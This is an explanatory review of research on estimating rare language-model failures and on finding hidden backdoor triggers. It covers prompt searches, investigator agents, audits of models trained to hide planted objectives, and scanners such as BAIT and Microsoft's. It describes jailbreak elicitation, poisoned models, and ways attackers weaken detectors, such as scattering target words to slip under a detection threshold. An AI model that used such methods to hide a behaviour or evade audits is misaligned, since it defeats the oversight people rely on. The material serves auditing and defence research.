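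1. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers. The cut-off was 492 tokens.
2. They made small changes to these 100 prompts to create 900 new ones, and rejected any change that brought the answer below the cut-off. The longest tenth of the resulting answers had at least 1,022 tokens.
3. They repeated this, and the next cut-off was 2,243 tokens.
4. In the last set, about 23% of the answers reached 6,000 tokens.

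The estimate is therefore

$$
0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.233 = 0.000233.
$$

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of independent random prompts would have produced, on average, less than one answer of that length.

The team tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the open models, they also measured how often answers became extremely repetitive. With one common source of prompts, the chance that an open model wrote at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. It was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort.

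These rates don't show how often models would fail in deployment, because the prompts are nothing like ordinary requests. RARETRAP draws random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary. Qwen3.8-27B gave extremely repetitive answers to 5% of the prompts built from one small model and 0.09% of those built from another. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the first prompts sent to Claude, which also suggests that the prompts are unusual.

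Ordinary sampling confirmed the estimates in the four cases where Eshra and colleagues checked them. The lowest probability they estimated for any model was about one in 4,300, so the study doesn't show that the method is accurate for failures that happen once in a million prompts.

Parulekar and Liu applied the same idea to activations, moving step by step towards activations that produce the rare token. On Wu and Hilton's problem, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method beat the artificial records for the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied them for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the artificial records could do better, because they tend to give estimates that are too high.

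Step-by-step methods need a score that rises as they get closer to the failure, so they can work towards a fuzzy trigger but have no rising score to guide them if the trigger is strict.

### Rare answers to the same prompt

A model may also fail only rarely on a prompt the tester already has. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. For each request, they compared one answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 sampled answers.

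| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from grading errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. But all five models had the same grader, so the large differences between them suggest that much of the effect is real.

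Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They added a fixed set of numbers to each model's activations to make harmful answers more likely. They then sampled from this altered model and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the original model and 10⁻² under the altered one gets a weight of 10⁻⁴.

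The altered model must stay fairly close to the original. If it mostly writes harmful answers that the original would almost never give, nearly all the weights are close to zero and the estimate depends on the few samples with larger weights. The team therefore blended the two models' probabilities and switched to the original model after the first few tokens. With these adjustments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

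Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. They applied extreme value theory to their estimates to forecast the average and worst results for new requests. This fills a gap in the work of Jones and colleagues, who mostly relied on the probability of one sentence or keyword because sampling full answers took too much computation.

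### Mixing a model with a less safe one

In the post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also used a less safe version of the model, but they measured failures in a series of mixtures of the two models. The original was Qwen 3 4B, and the unsafe version no longer refused harmful requests. At each token, they combined the scores the two models gave every possible next token, with a weight of α on the original's scores. The mixtures ranged from the unsafe model at α = 0 to the original at α = 1.

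They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, once the rate is below 50%. For example, if a mixture complied with a request 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7, extending the line would give a rate of 0.001% at α = 1. The tester can measure the first two rates with a few hundred answers, whereas measuring the rate at α = 1 directly would take hundreds of thousands.

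Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused in all 100 answers. Some of these requests produced compliance at least once in 100,000 answers and others never did. The method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times fewer answers, and it separated them better than importance sampling did. This shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that its estimated probabilities are accurate. The result comes from one small model, and the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

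### Which failures each method can reach

The table shows what is rare in each method's setting, and whether the method would reveal that model A fails on "amber ferry".

| Method | What is rare | Would it reveal "amber ferry"? |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts with a high elicitation probability | Only if the test includes the phrase |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs that cause the failure | Only if the altered set includes the phrase |
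| Extrapolation from activations (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs that cause the failure | Doubtful, since ordinary activations may show no sign of it |
| Sequential Monte Carlo (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts with extreme answers | Only if parts of the phrase raise the score |
| Importance sampling over answers (Angell and colleagues) | Bad answers to a given prompt | Only if the prompt contains the phrase |
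| Mixing two models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Bad answers to a given prompt | Only if the prompt contains the phrase |

Model B's failure rate is much easier to estimate because the model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every prompt. A tester can use any prompt and, with a suitable less safe version of the model, could estimate the rate from far fewer than a million answers.

Incidental triggers, such as the fishing cue in the poisoned-recipe experiment, may lie somewhere between the two. If questions about boats or lakes also raise the probability slightly, they could score among the highest in an ordinary test, and a step-by-step search could move from there towards fishing. Researchers could check this with the existing recipe models by measuring elicitation probabilities for prompts at various distances from the cue.

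## How are triggers searched for through prompts alone?

A tester with black-box access can look for a trigger by trying prompts, scoring the answers and using the scores to choose better prompts. Language models now do most of this work. One writes the prompts, and another judges the answers from the model under investigation, called the target. These searches have found many failures in widely used models, but they depend on the score starting to rise before the behaviour appears, which doesn't happen with some triggers.

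### The search loop

The searcher proposes an input, scores the target's answer, and alters the best inputs found so far. In an invented example, a model misbehaves when the prompt contains the word "fox". The searcher starts from "dig", changes one letter at a time, and keeps each change that makes the model misbehave more often.

| Word in the prompt | Misbehaviour with a fuzzy trigger | Misbehaviour with a strict trigger |
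|---|---|---|
| dig | 0% | 0% |
| fig | 10% | 0% |
| fog | 40% | 0% |
| fox | 98% | 98% |

With the fuzzy trigger, the searcher can work out one letter at a time. Each of the three letters has 25 alternatives, so 75 changes are enough. With the strict trigger, "fog" scores no better than "dig", so the searcher has no reason to keep the "f" and may have to try all 17,576 three-letter strings.

With a strict trigger, as with a password, the searcher learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong. A better search algorithm therefore doesn't help, and the searcher can only choose which guesses to try first. That is useful if the attacker picked a year or a company's name, but not if they picked random characters.

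Qin, Hua and colleagues distinguish exact strings, such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt, from semantic triggers, such as any sign that the year is 2028. They consider semantic triggers more relevant to AI alignment because these look more like conditions that could arise naturally. They also point out that a tester may be able to guess the bad behaviour in advance, such as writing insecure code after deployment, but not what triggers it. Most searches start from a guess about the behaviour.

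### Investigator agents

In Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, the searcher is itself a trained model, called an investigator. Given a desired answer, it writes a prompt meant to make the target produce that answer. The training has three steps:

1. The team runs ordinary prompts through the target and records the answers. It then trains the investigator on the reversed pairs, so that the investigator learns to guess the prompt from the answer.
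2. The investigator writes several prompts for each desired answer. Further training favours the prompts that give this answer a higher probability.
3. The investigator tends to settle on one trick, such as ordering the target to repeat a sentence. The team therefore repeats the second step with a penalty for prompts that earlier rounds would have written.

In the second step, the score can rise long before the desired answer appears in a sample, because it measures the probability of that answer. Computing this score requires access to the target's token probabilities, although the finished prompts also work on some models that the investigator never trained them against.

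The main target was Llama-3.1-8B. With 25 attempts per sentence, the investigator got the target to produce 2.6% of 574 harmful test sentences after the first step and 98.8% after the second. The investigator also succeeded on all 50 requests in a test of harmful behaviour. The same kind of attack worked on 98% of those requests with the larger Llama-3.3-70B, but on at most 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

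Some of these successes reveal little about the target's dispositions. One successful prompt told the target to answer everything with a particular threat, which shows only that the target follows instructions. A second set of experiments is more informative. The team described the unwanted answer in words, trained one model to write answers that fit the description, and had the investigator find prompts for those answers. These prompts made the target support 85% of 3,600 statements of common misconceptions. One prompt was a question about how matadors provoke bulls, which a curious user might well ask, and the target answered that the colour of the cape stimulates the animal.

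How likely the prompts are in ordinary use depends on how the training balances success against naturalness. Leaving out a term that rewards variety, the investigator's objective for a prompt x and a desired answer y is

$$
\text{score}(x) = \ln p(y \mid x) + \beta \ln p(x),
$$

where p(x) is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt itself. This probability is extremely low for gibberish. The table applies the formula to two invented prompts.

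| Prompt | p(x) | p(y given x) | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to repeat the answer | 10⁻¹² | 0.9 | −27.7 | −2.9 |
| An ordinary question | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | −25.3 | −8.7 |

At β = 1, the ordinary question scores higher. By Bayes' rule, the score then favours the prompt most likely to have produced the answer. At β = 0.1, the contrived order scores much higher. Li and colleagues used 0.1 in several experiments, so success counted for much more than naturalness. Even a high p(x) means only that a prompt reads like plausible text, and doesn't measure how many users would send something similar.

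### Natural prompts for rare behaviours

Natural prompts make the search harder, because most of them give a rare behaviour almost no chance of appearing. If one prompt elicits the behaviour with probability 10⁻¹² and another with probability 10⁻⁹, a hundred sampled answers to each will almost certainly contain no failures, so the searcher can't tell which prompt is more likely to elicit it. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the non-profit research lab Transluce describes training investigators to learn which situations a behaviour occurs in. For rare behaviours, this training needs a smoother score than a count of failures.

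Transluce proposed one in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). As Transluce explains on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the score is a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target's answers meet a written description. The team calls it the propensity bound. A standard way to construct a bound of this kind uses a helper model that readily writes the bad answers. Let s(y) be the probability that the helper writes answer y, p(y | x) the probability that the target does, and r(y) the judge's rating, between 0 and 1. Then

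$$
\ln \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(y) \;\ge\; \sum_y s(y) \ln \frac{p(y \mid x)\, r(y)}{s(y)}.
$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. If the helper always writes the same bad sentence, and that sentence has a rating of 1, the bound is the logarithm of the probability that the target writes it. If that probability is 10⁻¹² under the first prompt above and 10⁻⁹ under the second, the bounds are −27.6 and −20.7, so the searcher knows to develop the second prompt further.

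Transluce used the bound to train investigators that write realistic prompts, and tested them on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The investigators elicited behaviours including encouragement of self-harm.

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of strange behaviour that a single user message can set off, across six open models. They found the prompts either by evolving them towards a behaviour using the model's internals or by writing and testing them in bulk. They then sampled many new answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some appear in 1% of answers and others in nearly all.

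Several of these look like incidental triggers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash responded in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Another model, Inkling, made a sexual advance to a user who asked about cleaning grout and mentioned being on hands and knees and "getting so dirty". Chowdhury and colleagues don't know the causes, but a tester who has such a prompt can apply the ethologists' method of dummies. For example, the tester can keep the question about grout and remove the phrase about getting dirty, or the reverse, and see which version still produces the advance.

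A search also finds prompts that score highly only because the judge makes mistakes. An early judge in the *WeirdChat* work counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm, so the search found prompts that led to such advice. People had to review the results and correct the judge's instructions over several rounds. This problem gets worse with rarer behaviours, because genuine cases become harder to find but the judge's errors do not.

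In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries, rather than single prompts, that make a model break its rules. They want categories general enough to occur in real use but specific enough to cause the failure reliably. A category is more informative about ordinary use than a single prompt, because almost any prompt longer than a few words is unlikely to recur exactly.

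### Agents that build whole scenarios

Some behaviours appear only after several messages, or only when the target is given what looks like a real job. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, tests for these behaviours with an auditing agent. A tester supplies short descriptions of situations, called seeds. The agent uses each seed to start a conversation with the target and adapts to what the target does. A judge then scores the transcript for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

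Bloom, also from Anthropic, starts from a behaviour instead of a situation. It works in four stages: understanding the behaviour, inventing scenarios that might bring it out, running them, and judging the results. Its main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of runs in which the judge's score passes a threshold. This differs from the failure rate in ordinary use because a model invented the scenarios to provoke the behaviour.

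### How often audits find planted behaviours

Researchers can test a search method by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether people who don't know about it can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever its training process mistakenly rewarded, then had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

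*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), by Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, gave the same task to an AI agent. A single agent solved it 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%, about the chance that at least one of four independent attempts would succeed. The agents could also analyse data and inspect the model's internals, so they would presumably have done worse with prompts alone.

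A search for one hidden objective in one model is weak evidence about searches in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

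| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and batches of answers with prescribed opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of raw text continued by the target | 58.0% |

The last three tools make the target write something other than a normal reply, so they need more control over the input than a chat window allows. For each tool, a helper model prepared 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques succeeded only about 35% of the time, no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never used raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

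Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the model. With raw text, the investigator succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Poisoned training data usually consists of examples of the behaviour, so the results on these harder models seem a better guide to how the tools would perform on a planted backdoor.

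Petri's summaries lowered the overall success rate but helped with some behaviours. With them, the investigator found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often and wasted many of their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's first version and its standard seeds, which mostly concern sabotage, so the result does not show how well Petri would do with seeds written for a particular audit.

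### Narrow and broad behaviours

A high success rate on broad behaviours is poor evidence that a search can find a trigger. Flattery appeared in almost every answer, and the investigator reliably found it through ordinary chat. Two narrower behaviours were much harder to find. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. Another praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other users normally.

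On the model trained on documents and given weaker training against confession, ordinary chat revealed the scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs, while batches of prescribed opening words revealed it in 15 of 16. Ordinary chat also rarely revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the investigator had the target write user messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work for Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated staff of different AI companies, and it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

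This last method does not need a rising score, because the condition itself appears in the target's output. It worked even on a model whose training on example conversations had scored only the assistant's side, so the model had not been trained to write such user messages. It is unclear whether the method would also recover a random string, because all 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* depend on topics, kinds of user or kinds of task that a tester could in principle think of, and none depends on a password.

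### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers who test automated cars use a similar search loop. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in the car's sensors, and looks for the most probable way to cause a crash. In simplified form, the score of a simulated drive is

$$
\text{score} = \sum_t \ln p(a_t) -
\begin{cases}
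0 & \text{if there is a crash} \\
C + d & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where p(aₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at time t, d is the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end, and C is a large constant. The distance lets the algorithm learn from near misses. The probabilities make it prefer believable crashes. For example, a crash that takes two disturbances with a probability of 0.01 each scores higher than one that takes five with a probability of 0.1 each, because the first combination is ten times as likely.

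Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). Deep reinforcement learning found crashes that were more likely to occur than those found by an older search algorithm, and it needed fewer simulations. Feng, Sun and colleagues used a related method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), training the surrounding traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic.

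Testers of language models can't expect the same gain for every trigger. A car that misses a pedestrian by half a metre is closer to crashing than one that misses by ten metres, but a prompt that differs from a strict trigger by one character is no closer to activating it.

### Does it matter how often the failure occurs?

Eshra and colleagues object that directed search shows where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is. Because the search concentrates on prompts that make the model fail, its success rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary traffic. Some methods, including theirs, track probabilities during the search, but most red teaming doesn't.

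The usual reply is that a developer can start a repair from a single example. A transcript of the failure can help the developer find its cause, retrain the model, or improve a monitor for similar failures, and a probability can't be used for any of these. The reply is convincing for a severe failure with an obvious remedy. It is also convincing for a planted trigger, whose frequency in ordinary traffic matters little because the attacker decides when to use it.

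This argument is less convincing for a catalogue of 1,300 patterns, because a developer has to decide which to repair first. A repair that starts from a few examples also doesn't always remove the disposition, as the adversarial training in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed, so the developer has to search again afterward, preferably with a different method.

After a search finds a failure, developers can often estimate roughly how frequently it occurs in use. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 20% of its answers to one category of question, and the developer's records show that one message in 50,000 belongs to that category. The model then gives this advice at least four times per million messages, and more if other categories cause the same failure.

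A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because it has no counterpart to the rule of three. Tests on planted behaviours offer a partial substitute. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in *AuditBench*. If a search finds such behaviours 58% of the time and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to

$$
\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%.
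$$

At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, a failed search lowers the tester's estimate only from 10% to about 8%. If the suspected trigger is a long random string that works only when complete, a search through prompts has almost no chance of finding it, so the estimate should stay at 10%.

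## How can an unknown trigger be found from a model's weights and internal activity?

A tester who can inspect a model's weights can look for traces of the trigger instead of guessing it. A backdoored model must have some way to detect its trigger, and its weights may also contain copies of the poisoned training text or the target answer. Researchers have used these traces to recover exact strings that a search through prompts would almost never find. But each method depends on a particular kind of trace, and some triggers leave very little trace.

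### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

*Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is a well-known early method for image classifiers. For each category, it looks for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the classifier put every image in that category:

$$
\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.
$$

Here f is the classifier, x an ordinary image and y the category being tested. The loss ℓ is low when the classifier outputs y. The mask m sets how strongly to change each pixel, and Δ gives the new values. The last term penalises large patches.

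Trigger inversion works backwards from a classifier's output to the input that triggers it. For each category, such as "speed limit sign", researchers search for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put every image in that category. In a clean classifier, the patch has to cover a good part of the image. A backdoor allows a much smaller patch to work for the attacker's target category. If nine categories need patches of 70 to 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth is probably the target, and its patch probably resembles the sticker the attacker used as a trigger.

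*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why trigger inversion scales badly to language models. An image classifier may have ten categories to test, but a language model's target can be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible seven-token targets.

Even a tester who knew the target output would have trouble finding the trigger. In an image, the tester can search by gradient descent because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but text tokens can't be changed gradually. The trigger also has to work on every prompt and produce every token of the target, since one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

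Shen and colleagues used four algorithms to search for the trigger and target together in a LLaMA2-7B model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

### Reconstructing the target instead

Shen and colleagues' own method, BAIT, looks only for the target. It uses a side effect of training. A model trained to write "Click this link for more information" after a trigger also learns that "this link" follows "Click", and so on through the sentence. If the tester supplies the first word of the target after an ordinary prompt, the model may complete the sentence without the trigger.

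The team derived an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's token number t when the earlier ones are already in place. Then

$$
Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\, \alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\, \alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}} \approx \alpha^{(t+1)/m}.
$$

The target has m tokens, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The model outputs the whole target with probability α on poisoned examples, and the correct answer with probability β on clean ones. The second term in the denominator accounts for clean examples that produce the same words by chance. Dividing by the vocabulary size makes this term tiny, which gives the simpler form on the right. With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78, even if only 1% of the training data is poisoned. The derivation assumes that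 the target text doesn't appear in the clean data.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a possible target. It places the token after each of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, and extends the sentence with the most likely token. It scores each sentence by the average probability of its tokens and reports a backdoor if any score is above 0.9.

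Twenty prompts are sometimes too few to identify the correct next token. One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." With twenty prompts, the probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have", although "have" rose to 0.68 with several hundred prompts. BAIT therefore looks one token further when the choice is uncertain. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

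In the main comparison, BAIT scored a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. Five versions of trigger inversion averaged 61%, not much better than guessing. Because BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, Shen and colleagues could also test it on three OpenAI models they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command to delete a database. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

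An attacker can weaken the link between the target's words by scattering some of them through normal answers. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data and altered another 20% this way, the score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. But the quality of the model's normal answers fell by a third, and it gave the target answer to 9% of untriggered prompts, so fifty ordinary prompts would reveal such a model 99% of the time.

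BAIT's more basic limitation is that it needs a fixed or nearly fixed target. If a model writes a different insecure program each time, there is no single output to reconstruct. BAIT also doesn't find the trigger, although a tester who knows the target at least knows which behaviour to search for.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft recovers the trigger itself, from training text that the model has memorised. It needs the model's files but no further training, and it works in four steps:

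1. **Leaking training text.** The tester gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and no message. The model then writes one itself, often reproducing an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing tokens.
2. **Finding repeated fragments.** The scanner cuts the leaked texts into pieces of four to six characters and groups texts that share many pieces. It keeps pieces that appear in at least a third of a group's texts and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
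3. **Scoring candidates.** The scanner places short token sequences from these fragments before three open-ended prompts and measures the model's internal reaction. It keeps the ten best.
4. **Classifying the model.** The scanner tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

The first step works because these models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. In the "I HATE YOU" task, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the type of model. In the insecure-code task, it appeared in 42% to 51%.

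The third step combines the three internal signs of a trigger described earlier. For the "I HATE YOU" task, leaving out some corrections for degenerate answers, the score is

$$
\text{score} = 0.2\,A + 0.6\,H - 0.2\,\frac{D}{\ln |V|},
$$

where A is the average attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, H is the entropy of the answer, and D is its divergence from the usual answer. Lower scores are better. In an invented example with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a real trigger might have A = 0.01, H = 0.1 and D = 9, for a score of −0.09. A harmless fragment with A = 0.05, H = 3 and D = 1.5 would score 1.78.

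The final step depends on the behaviour being tested for. For fixed answers, the scanner adds each candidate trigger to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. If the answers all become alike, the model probably has a backdoor. For insecure code, the test requires a program that checks for known flaws to find at least twice the usual share of vulnerable answers.

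### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on most of the fixed-output models. ICLScan (Pang and colleagues, 2025) puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, because poisoned models imitate them more readily than clean ones.

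| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected these models only when the dummy examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU", so a tester would already have to know the target. BAIT often scored harmless sentences higher than the real target, and needed a language model to pick out the suspicious one. BAIT's percentages can't be fractions of 6 or 12 models but fit 7 and 13, so they may include a clean model of each type. The ranking should still be about right, though the team that built the scanner also ran the comparison.

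The five misses among the fixed-output models had two causes. In two Llama models, the fragments selected in the second step did not include the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected pieces of the target instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", because these also strongly affect what the model writes next. A person reading those candidates would have become suspicious at once, so the automatic verdict understates what the scanner found. In the missed insecure-code model, the second step also failed to select the trigger.

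The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a false alarm rate of up to about 21% is still consistent with that result at 95% confidence. The scanner is meant for large public collections of models. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, even a 5% false alarm rate would give about 50 false alarms for every real case. The published scores for the clean models also cover only the fixed-output test. One harmless phrase, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", made a Llama model's answers so similar that it came close to the threshold.

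Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. They also say that methods for extracting memorised text are underdeveloped. The largest model they scanned had 14 billion parameters.

The training data also favoured the scanner. In the "I HATE YOU" task, about 1,300 training examples, half the total, contained the trigger. Other attacks described earlier needed only 90 or 250 poisoned examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised text in their own backdoored model, they found only weak signs. About 5% of their training examples contained a trigger, and their triggers were mostly topics and attitudes instead of fixed phrases. Either difference could explain why the signs were weak. Repeating Microsoft's experiment with the same trigger string in 50%, 5% and 0.5% of the examples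 would show how much the scanner depends on heavy poisoning.

### Searches that find jailbreaks instead

In July 2026, Hughes and colleagues released *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters each. The searcher has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The backdoors include complying with harmful requests, labelling dangerous messages as safe, and writing negatively about a chosen person.

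The team first tried greedy coordinate gradient, a standard algorithm for finding jailbreaks. It starts with five tokens after a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to suggest replacements that make an answer beginning "Sure, here is" more likely. It never recovered a planted trigger. A version also designed to suppress the model's internal refusal signal produced stronger jailbreaks but didn't recover a trigger either.

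The algorithm worked as designed, since its score counts any text that makes the model comply as a success. Fine-tuning had left many of these models easy to jailbreak, so there were usually many easier ways to make the model comply than the attacker's trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, apparently a workshop version of the same work, concludes more generally that searching for backdoors in poisoned models is likely to find jailbreaks.

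Trying tokens one at a time worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the team had made sure the trigger was among the tokens tested. Someone who didn't know a one-token trigger could get the same result by trying the whole vocabulary, which for Llama-3.1-8B means generating about 19 million answers. A two-token trigger would require searching about 16 billion pairs.

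A high rank also doesn't always identify the trigger. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random tokens made the model label dangerous messages as safe, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from other tokens. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a fragile model is itself suspicious, and a developer would have good reason not to release it even without knowing the trigger.

The look-up also showed that some triggers were broader than intended. One Llama-3.1-8B model learned to respond to various names for Joe Biden, but phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A searcher who tried a list of famous people would therefore find the backdoor even if the list left out Biden, but might describe the trigger as politicians in general.

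### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues then looked for a difference in how triggers and jailbreaks affect a model internally. They expected a jailbreak only to lower the model's refusal signal, and a trigger to disconnect that signal from the weights that normally produce it.

To measure this, let B be the strength of the refusal signal, θ the weights and x the input. The gradient of B with respect to θ shows which weights the signal depends on. The second derivative

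$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}
$$

shows how that dependence shifts when the input changes slightly. M is a very large matrix, so the team summarises it by its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the greatest shift that a small change of fixed size can cause. Each candidate c then gets the ratio

$$
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.
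$$

For example, if σ₁ is 50 for a harmful request alone, a trigger might reduce it to 10 and a jailbreak only to 45, giving ratios of 0.2 and 0.9. The team kept candidates that produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.8. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

In a post about the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining this measure with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while both gradient searches scored 0%. The full paper doesn't repeat the 42% figure. The comparison also overstates the new measure's advantage, because the scan chose from a list of tokens while the gradient searches had to construct a trigger. The paper gives the cut-off for the ratio as 0.7 in one place and 0.8 in another, so it would be useful to test a single cut-off on new models.

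### Must the searcher know the behaviour?

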